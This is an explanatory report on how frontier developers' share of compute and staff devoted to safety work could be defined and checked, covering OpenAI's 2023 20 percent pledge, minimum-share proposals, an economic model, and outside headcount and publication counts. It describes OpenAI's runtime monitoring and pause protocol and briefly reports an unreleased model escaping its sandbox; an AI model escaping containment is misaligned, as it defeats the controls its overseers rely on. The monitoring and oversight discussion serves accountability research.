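# What counts as safety work at AI developers, and how claims about its share of resources could be checked

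## What is a developer's safety share, and who wants to know it?

A developer's safety share is the amount of resources it devotes to safety work, as a fraction of some total. Here, "developers" means frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies give figures without a shared definition, and outsiders cannot inspect their accounts, so readers who see "6 percent" or "20 percent" in the news have little way to tell what it means. The core of safety work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who supervise them. Safety work also includes tests for dangerous capabilities and the filters and monitoring that run while a model is in use. Some people would also count a good deal of security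 and product work, while others would not.

A frontier developer has compute, staff and money to divide. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips over time, and it can be measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or cost. The three resources overlap, since money buys the other two. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent from cloud providers, so for these two companies compute is largely a rental expense. Even so, safety's share of one resource is a poor guide to its share of another. Anthropic warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team that mostly reads and reasons could account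 for a fair part of the payroll and use almost none of the chips.

Most of the public figures concern compute, which has three main uses. The first is training and experiments. Training produces a model from data, and the final training run is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. The second use is serving customers by running trained models, which is called inference. The third is internal use, which overlaps with the other two because a developer that uses its own models for research is running inference for R&D. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and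 engineering at any one time in August 2026, on its most-used internal platform alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, with a larger share going to R&D the year before.

A safety share needs a numerator (the work that counts as safety), a denominator (the total) and a period. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, and about 12 percent within the portion of R&D that AI systems drive. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave this as 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". That wording narrows the numerator a lot, because monitoring means only watching models at work, and it widens the denominator, because a company's computing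 resources include whatever serves customers. If a company uses half its compute for R&D, 6 percent of its R&D compute is 3 percent of its total.

A safety share needs a stated period because a developer's total resources can grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, so a team that held a fifth of the chips at the start of that year and received no more would have held about a twentieth at the end. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent was also tied to a fixed amount, the compute that the company had secured by then.

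People want to know a developer's safety share because AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, and the developer decides how to divide their labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. By August, according to Mint, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work under human supervision. The same agents can make the next model stronger or work on keeping it under control. A developer that assigns nearly all of them to making it stronger may well have the new model before it has any reliable way to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at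 the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, proposes that once automated research passes a risk threshold, governments should give companies reasons to move resources out of the riskiest work and into safety or the spread of existing AI. Checking whether resources had moved would require knowing how they were allocated before.

### The calls for a minimum share

Some researchers want more than disclosure. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public research funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety and ethical use. They count a wide range of work towards that third, including honesty and oversight of AI systems, interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model), and tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment.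 They also include robustness in unfamiliar situations, bias reduction, the assessment of risk in its social setting, and defences against AI-enabled attacks on society at large. A company could meet much of this target with work its product teams want anyway, especially robustness.

The denominator is R&D spending, which excludes the cost of serving customers. Bengio and colleagues don't specify a period, and they describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is a little puzzling. If the whole budget goes to either safety or capability research, a third for safety leaves two-thirds for capabilities, and the two are comparable only loosely. They would be equal at one-third each only if the remaining third went to something else. As evidence of the present shortfall, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety,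 but a count of papers doesn't measure how far any company's budget falls below one-third.

The more recent proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It measures the safety share as a percentage of all of a company's compute. Among several options for slowing the development of more capable models, the group suggests that the US government require frontier developers to spend at least, for example, 70 percent of their compute on inference for outside customers and 25 percent on "transparent" safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Donating compute to outside safety nonprofits would also count. The numbers are tentative, and the group says it spent most of a week on them.

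A demand for a third of R&D is very different from a demand for a quarter of all resources. For a company that divides its spending evenly between R&D and customers, a third of R&D is about 17 percent of the total. In the AI Futures Project's example, safety would receive 25 of the 30 percentage points that do not serve customers, or more than 80 percent of R&D.

AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether a company has published the results and code from research done with the required share of compute, instead of judging whether that research counts as safety work. It argues that a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because the company knows more than the regulator does and most research will probably be a mixture of the two. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with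 every competitor. The requirement would start at around 5 percent, so that little would be lost if all the research turned out to be capability research. It would rise towards 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

The group acknowledges that a company will hesitate to use its production code in an experiment it has to publish, and that safety research on something other than the real system may be less valuable. The rules would therefore let a company withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The group regards another scheme as competitive with this one. In that scheme, the research stays private, and auditors with access to the company verify that the compute is used for safety and estimate how much the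 company would gain by building any capability insights into its own models.

AI Futures Project does not consider minimum shares the best policy available. In its modelling, a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can contribute more to safety research. It would prefer a ceiling on assessed risk if competent assessors existed. The advantages of shares are that an auditor can count them and that a government would find it hard to misuse them against a company it dislikes.

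### What a fixed split would cost

A legislator who fixes a share has to do so before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, has built an economic model in which one can put a price on that ignorance. A single lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and the three shares sum to one, so that each extra point for safety has to come from one of the other two. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives: a lab that halves this share slows to about 71 percent of its former pace. Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge scales down the risk of losing control of AI at every later date. With a safety share s, and 5 percent as the starting point, the speed of learning relative to that starting point is

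½ + ½ √(s / 5%).

The first half stands for what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying its deployed models. The second half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator then looks for the split with the lowest probability of catastrophe, subject to a cap on the services that customers lose and a 12-month limit on delaying any capability.

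The model's reference split gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan marks all three numbers as assumed in the table of inputs, so the split is not a description of the industry. For comparison, the table also lists Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent for safety, but that is a share of research compute, while the model's 5 percent is a share of all compute. As a share of research compute, safety in the reference split would be 5 parts in 55, or about 9 percent.

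The risk numbers are assumptions too. The reference path has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which Gan takes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. If the regulator can cut customers' services by at most 11.5 percent, it can raise the safety share to 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent. These results follow from the assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

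Gan also considers a regulator who must commit to one constant split without knowing how safety research works, and tries 13 versions of how it might work. In some it is less productive, in some its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and in some the danger persists after the period of rapid progress ends. In ten of the 13, safety work does nothing to advance capability, and not knowing which version is true raises the catastrophe probability by at most 0.28 percentage points over what a fully informed regulator would reach with the same choice of constant splits. In the other three, safety compute also speeds up capability research, and the increase is as large as 5.9 points under the 11.5 percent cap and more than 8 under looser ones. This contrast holds when Gan varies the other parameters.

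The reason is that safety work's effect on capability changes how much delay and lost service a split causes. If there is no effect, the regulator can calculate both in advance, whatever safety research achieves. But if safety work also improves the models, customers get better service sooner, and the same split causes less delay and lost service than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this would have set a higher safety share, so the loss comes from setting it too low. In the case where all freed compute can serve customers, knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate the 5.9-point shortfall, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged.

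The model behind these results assumes that the regulator sees the three uses of compute without error. The shortfall arises even though every chip-hour is labeled correctly, because the label "safety" does not show how much the work advances capability. A definition that settled only which projects count as safety would not show this either. Gan assumes that, in the three troublesome cases, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio to model its own proposal, counting 25 points of safety compute as 5 points of capability research. Neither derives the ratio from a developer's records.

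## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

In July 2023 OpenAI made a pledge that most people understood as a promise to devote a fifth of its compute to safety. The company was setting up a research team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. By the end of May 2024 both had left, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and people familiar with its work had told Fortune that the team never received the promised compute. Two months later OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its commitment. These accounts may both be true, because some readings of the pledge promise many times more compute than others.

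### The wording

The pledge appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, the company announces a new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Because both passages say "to date", the 20% applies only to compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, not to anything it rented or bought later.

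Descriptions of the promise soon left out those two words. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted a post in which Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which includes compute secured after the announcement, while the original wording does not.

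"Secured" is vague as well. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, so "secured" could cover the chips it is running today, chips that a cloud provider has yet to deliver, or several years' use of both. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much compute it had secured or how the 20 percent would apply across the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

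### What the readings amount to

Suppose OpenAI's fleet is 100 units in the first year of the pledge and quadruples every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025. The fleet would be 400 units in the second year, 1,600 in the third and 6,400 in the fourth.

The pledge could be a promise of capacity, meaning that OpenAI would reserve 20 of the original 100 units for alignment researchers for four years. It could also be a promise of a fixed quantity of chip-hours. A fifth of what 100 units produce in one year is equivalent to 20 units running for one year, or five units running for four years. But the choice of one year is arbitrary. If OpenAI had leased the 100 units for four years and counted the whole lease as secured, a fifth of the chip-hours would equal the total under the capacity reading.

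The table shows units for each year, with the share of that year's fleet in brackets. The top row follows the reading that many people took from the news, that OpenAI promised a fifth of whatever compute it has at the time.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the growing fleet | 20 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 320 (20%) | 1,280 (20%) | 20% |
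| Twenty units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (1.25%) | 20 (0.3%) | 0.9% |
| Five units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.3%) | 5 (0.08%) | 0.2% |
| One unit a year, the rest at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.25%) | 1 (0.06%) | 17 (0.3%) | 0.2% |

Over four years, the top row adds up to 1,700 units running for a year, 85 times the 20 in each of the bottom two rows. The bottom row also shows how little of its compute OpenAI would have to give up if it delivered late. It would put off 17 of the 20 units until the fourth year, when they would be about a quarter of one percent of its fleet.

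Estimates of OpenAI's actual computing fleet give much the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet was equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it had secured by July 2023, but if the December 2023 figure is a reasonable substitute, a fifth would be about 20,600 chips. That would be 5.3 percent of the fleet at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025.

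The percentage also depends on the unit of measurement. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 2.1 percent of the later capacity measured in power, but 1.2 percent measured in H100-equivalents. The power figure is higher because newer chips do more computing per watt, so if a team keeps its old chips, its share of computing shrinks faster than its share of power.

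### What the team received

About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn of Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got a special allocation. They said it received a far smaller amount through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but by the sources' account OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team's requests down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

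The sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, Altman returned within days, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

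Anonymous sources may hold grudges, but these people also had a reason to stay quiet, since several feared for their jobs or equity. Leike also made part of the complaint under his own name, writing after he resigned that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The most telling part of the account is that the team asked for more chips during its first year and was refused. Without those refusals, one could defend a small early budget by pointing to OpenAI's research plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level first and then scale it up with vast amounts of compute. Most of the chips would naturally come late under that plan.

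All the sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That is strong evidence against the reading in which the team holds 20 of the 100 units from the start. It is weaker evidence against the reading in which the team gets five units a year, because "nowhere near 20" could describe 4 as well as 1. The sources' account also doesn't cover alignment work that other teams may have done.

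daily.dev's one-paragraph summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, attributes a more precise figure to a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which it says found that the team received only 1 to 2 percent of compute. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the long investigation on 6 April, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that it draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The daily.dev summary does not give the source of the figure, the total or dates behind it, or any reply from OpenAI, so this second-hand figure shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

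Even if the figure of 1 to 2 percent is accurate, its meaning depends on the total it refers to. If the total is the compute secured by July 2023, the team had one or two of the 100 units, well short of even five. If it is the fleet at the time, the number of units grows with the fleet. At fourfold annual growth, 100 units in July 2023 become about 330 by the middle of May 2024, when the team closed, and 1 to 2 percent of 330 is between 3 and 7 units. The team could therefore have been on schedule for five units a year in its last weeks, even though a 1 to 2 percent share looks like a clear breach of the promise.

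### The restatement

On 22 July 2024 five US senators sent Altman a dozen questions. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it would take, and if not, what the actual percentage was. They left out the pledge's words "secured to date", which made the commitment sound larger than it was. They also made the question easier for OpenAI by asking about AI safety in general, when the company had promised work on superintelligence, and by requesting the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

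Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described this as a promise to allocate 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI's letter was more precise about which resources counted, referring to those the company "had secured". Its other terms were looser than those of the original promise. OpenAI replaced four years with "a multi-year period" and superintelligence alignment with AI safety, and said that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The letter included no schedule and no figure for the compute used so far.

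Altman repeated the message in a post the next day, writing that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". This time the word "secured" was missing, so a reader could easily take the figure to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduced the post but paraphrased the figure as "up to 20%", which turns a minimum into a maximum.

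The original announcement supports OpenAI's position that the commitment was always company-wide. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, from new methods to deployment. So the 20 percent was probably never meant for one team alone, although readers could easily think it was, because the phrase "this effort" came straight after the news of the team.

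The restatement is a poor match for the original promise about what the compute was for. OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work, OpenAI could meet the commitment partly by counting work it was doing before it made the promise. The most natural reading of the 2023 text lies between the two positions. On that reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then for superintelligence alignment, whichever teams do the work.

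There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. After the team closed, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating it from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start. Kahn reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism similarly, writing of a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". If they are right, disbanding a separate team could even improve safety research, but it would still make the 20 percent harder to check. Because the team had a single budget, people familiar with its work could tell Fortune that it hadn't received the chips. When the same work is spread over many projects, no one person can see that the total has fallen short.

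### Can anyone tell whether OpenAI kept the promise?

If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it almost certainly broke the promise. OpenAI could have kept it only by giving the team the full amount in the ten months before the team closed in May 2024, and every source who spoke to Fortune denies that the team got anything close to that.

If the promise covered superintelligence alignment work by any team, public evidence does not show whether OpenAI kept it. The accounts of the team's budget make an early shortfall likely, since the team was the company's main effort in the field, but they do not cover what other teams did or what OpenAI has done since. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. If the promise allows OpenAI to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, even its complete records could not yet prove a breach.

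If any safety work counts, OpenAI may well have met the terms without any special effort. As a rough guide, Anthropic's figure for safety is about 6 percent of R&D compute. If OpenAI had used the same share at the end of 2025, with half its compute going to R&D, safety would have had about 3 percent of the fleet, or some 52,000 H100-equivalents. That is two and a half times the 20,600 in a fifth of the 2023 fleet. A fifth of the fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about 349,000, or 40 percent of all R&D compute. OpenAI has published nothing to show that it uses that much compute for safety, and its 2023 wording doesn't require it to.

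For the pledge to be testable, OpenAI needed to state the total compute that the 20 percent was a share of, in a specified unit, and whether that total included undelivered chips. It needed to set a minimum for each year or quarter, so that a shortfall would show before the pledge period ended. It also needed to list the kinds of work that qualified and choose whether to count the chips available to researchers or the chip-hours they used. That choice matters because low usage could mean either that researchers left available chips idle or that OpenAI refused their requests. Finally, OpenAI had to commit to publishing the result in a form that an outsider could audit.

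OpenAI could have specified all this in a sentence or two. For example, it could have promised to keep at least 20,000 H100-equivalents available for superintelligence alignment in every quarter until July 2027, and to publish the chip-hours used and the requests it refused. It could still resolve much of the dispute by releasing the base figure from July 2023 and a quarterly record of the compute alignment projects have used since.

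## What do developers and outside counts say today?

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had moved resources into safety work. These announcements describe a change, so calculating safety's share also requires knowing how much the company devoted to safety before and its total resources. The companies have mostly not disclosed those two figures. Outsiders have tried to estimate the share by counting from public sources, such as staff profiles on LinkedIn and lists of published research.

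### Anthropic's transfer of staff

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage where he says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

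The essay also covered staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (the classifiers and access limits that operate while a model is in use). Most came from the teams for pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results). More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes this second group as technical employees. Neither article makes clear whether the "dozens" include the product engineers Anthropic had moved in August.

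Mathur gives no figure for how many people worked on these projects beforehand, and no total for the company. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts Anthropic at roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double its size a few months earlier. Suppose it had doubled again, to 4,600, by November 2026, and the two groups total 150 people. If 119 people worked on safety before, as an outside count found in March, the transfer more than doubles the safety staff, to 269, or about 6 percent of the company. If 500 people did, the transfer adds 30 percent, for a total of 650, or 14 percent of the company, which is equally consistent with Amodei's announcement.

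The definition is broad, and Mathur gives no breakdown across the four kinds of project. Security seems to account for much of the work. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun replacing outside software with its own. It also plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, which it would want to keep from competitors anyway. The headline on Mathur's article calls all of this "safety work", so a reader who takes that to mean alignment research could easily overestimate how many of the 100 will be doing such research.

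The articles also don't say how long the transfer will last. People on a pretraining team have less to do while pretraining is on hold, so Anthropic would lose fairly little by lending them to other projects until January, but a lot by giving up senior technical leaders for good. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could rule out "safety-washing", meaning that Anthropic was presenting an ordinary gap between training runs as a safety measure. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible if a large training run secretly went ahead, but less so if staff drift back to their old teams over several months, because nobody inside would see a single event to report. A third reader took the transfer as a sign of sincerity because it is a sacrifice, but the size of that sacrifice depends on how long people stay.

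Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work can use the model as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. He describes the rule as an experiment and says the company could extend the period. Headcounts would not reflect the rule because it moves no staff, and compute figures might not change much because older models can continue capability research in the meantime.

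### OpenAI's shift of compute

OpenAI's statements concern compute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME in August, reported that the company had paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Sam Altman told Heath, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, "We've shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research," but also to new monitoring systems. Altman did not say how much compute was shifted or how it was divided between research and monitoring.

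The division matters because monitoring can use a great deal of compute without anyone doing more research. According to a separate OpenAI post, detectors in the new system inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

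Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. For every 100 chip-hours of that work, OpenAI uses about another 20 for monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined 120. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023. Converting it into a share of the company's total compute would require knowing how much of OpenAI's activity the system covers.

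In a September 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly put the overall shift to safety at 5 to 10 percent of compute. It is unclear from that statement alone whether he meant all of OpenAI's compute or only R&D compute. If he meant only R&D compute, and OpenAI still uses about half its compute for R&D, the shift is about half as large as it would be if he meant all compute. The statement also doesn't include safety's share before the shift, so readers can't use it to work out the current share.

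The definition is just as important, because monitoring could account for the whole figure if Chen was counting it. With a 20 percent overhead, monitoring takes up 5 percent of all compute once it covers about a quarter of everything else OpenAI runs, and 10 percent once it covers a little over half. OpenAI could then have moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety without giving alignment researchers any more. Altman's remark suggests that they did get more, but he didn't say how much.

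How long the shift lasts also depends on what it consists of. A research allocation lasts until the company reassigns the chips, while monitoring compute rises and falls with the activity it covers. If OpenAI doubles its monitored training runs, it will use about twice as much compute to monitor them, and the safety total will grow because capability work has grown.

### The Glass.ai headcount

The most detailed outside estimate of safety staff appeared in a Bloomberg Opinion column in March 2026. When developers declined to give staffing figures, the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 percent. Anthropic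 had 119 of the 373, which would be about 5 percent of its staff, based on the 2,300 employees Observer reports for the end of 2025. The share at the other three companies combined would be about 3 percent.

Glass.ai used a generous definition of safety work, which covered aligning AI tools with human values, keeping the tools secure, and trying to prevent harm to users' mental health. It also searched widely for people who might do such work, including those with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", "fellows" on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws. Bug bounty participants are often outsiders, so the safety count includes people who are not among the 11,000 employees.

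Undercounting is probably the larger error. Glass.ai can find only what people make public, and someone who protects model weights from theft has a good reason not to advertise it. People who list a generic title without describing their work are also hard to identify. A count of full-time safety staff also misses part-time contributions. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do the work of 100 full-time people, but the count includes none of them.

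OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. xAI did not respond. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said that an extensive team contributed across the company. Anthropic said that safety was embedded across its key teams, and that 119 was well below the number of "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". Anthropic's second point is more useful than its first because a company can count the people whose main job is safety, although it would have to settle some borderline cases, as Glass.ai did. The figure of 119 may well be too low, since a search of public profiles can miss many people, but without a number from Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is 150 or 600.

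The columnist argues that a few hundred people are too few to oversee such a consequential technology, and describes where companies put their money as "the real measure". But the same column cites Google DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding, which came largely from a core team of about a dozen people in a workforce of about 4,000. A small team with talented people and enough compute can evidently achieve a lot, and a headcount doesn't measure talent or compute.

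The percentage also depends on which total is used. The 11,000 employees include people in sales, recruitment and other jobs that have little to do with research. The listing for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with Chen, describes OpenAI's research organisation as a 500-person lab. A hundred safety researchers would be a fifth of that lab but only about 1% of all employees. The smaller total is better for studying how the company divides its scientific talent. But many safeguards and security staff work outside research, so anyone using that total would have to leave those staff out of the safety count too.

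### Counting publications

Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a 60 percent chance of being about safety counts as a safety publication and one with a 40 percent chance does not. Research that serves both safety and capabilities is therefore counted either entirely as safety or not at all, based on its title.

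From these yes-or-no results, Finke estimated how the share of publications about safety had changed at each company. The method fits connected straight lines to the results, on the assumption that the share changes without sudden jumps. The estimated share rises at OpenAI, rises slightly at Google DeepMind, and falls at Anthropic. Finke calls the fall at Anthropic the biggest surprise in the data, since people in the field generally regard Anthropic as the company most devoted to safety.

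Finke acknowledges weaknesses in the analysis. The companies publish different things in different places. A paper in Google DeepMind's index is less significant than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. The analysis gives every item the same weight, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year. In a later version posted to a discussion forum, Finke adds that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, and suggests weighting papers by number of authors. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post in a typical year would change that year's share by about 17 percentage points.

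Readers of the forum version pointed out that Finke's program had not searched a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts. Finke accepted the correction and planned a second version. The omission lowers Anthropic's measured share, and it could also explain some of the fall if Anthropic has put more of its safety posts on that site over time. Finke also suggests that the share could have fallen without any decline in safety research if the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, started publishing more.

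A deeper objection in the same discussion is that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help competitors improve their best models, but are more willing to publish safety work. Finke had expected successful capability research to appear after a delay of about six months, but the objector replied that most of it never appears. This can make safety's share of publications much larger than its share of research. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, of which 10 concern safety, and publishes eight of those and four of the other 90. Safety then accounts for two-thirds of its publications but a tenth of its research. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only two of the 90, safety's share of publications rises to 80 percent even though the research hasn't changed. Growing secrecy could explain OpenAI's rising trend.

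Google DeepMind's figure also has a bias in the opposite direction. The company does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which it can publish without helping its rivals. These papers lower safety's share of its publications, but they are weak evidence of how it divides its effort on frontier models. A ranking of the three companies by published share would therefore partly reflect how much unrelated science, such as biology, each one publishes.

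The publication estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite covers all AI research, including research at universities, so it is weak evidence about any one developer. Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the exercise. The index grades companies on their safety practices, but it doesn't establish what share of their resources goes to safety work.

### How each source would register the same change

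Some of these sources reflect a change later than others, as Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people illustrates. The company's statement was in the news the day Amodei published it, before everyone had moved. A LinkedIn search might find very little for months, because someone who goes from pretraining to security can remain a "member of technical staff". Publications would reflect the change later still, and only in part, since companies have little reason to publish the details of how they protect their model weights.

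Readers who add up company statements are likely to overestimate how much safety work is being done, even if every statement is true, because companies announce increases more readily than decreases. If half of the people Anthropic transferred returned to pretraining in the spring, the company would have less reason to announce that than it had to announce the transfer. Anyone who had added "AI safety" to a profile might leave it there, and papers written over the winter would be coming out just as the staff went back. For a while, safety publications could increase while the number of people doing safety work fell.

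A headcount also omits the growing amount of work AI agents do. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that rate, people account for about a quarter of all workdays. If 5 percent of staff work on safety and use agents half as much as the average employee, safety receives about 3 percent of the combined workdays. If they use agents twice as much as average, it receives almost 9 percent. Even a perfect list of everyone's jobs would not show how much safety staff use agents.

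Outside counts would be more useful if someone repeated them. If Glass.ai ran the same search every year, it would miss people without public profiles each time, but a large rise or fall in the count might still reflect a real change, even if each total was wrong. This works only if job titles keep their meaning, because a company could raise the count by renaming its infrastructure security group "AI safety" without changing anyone's work.

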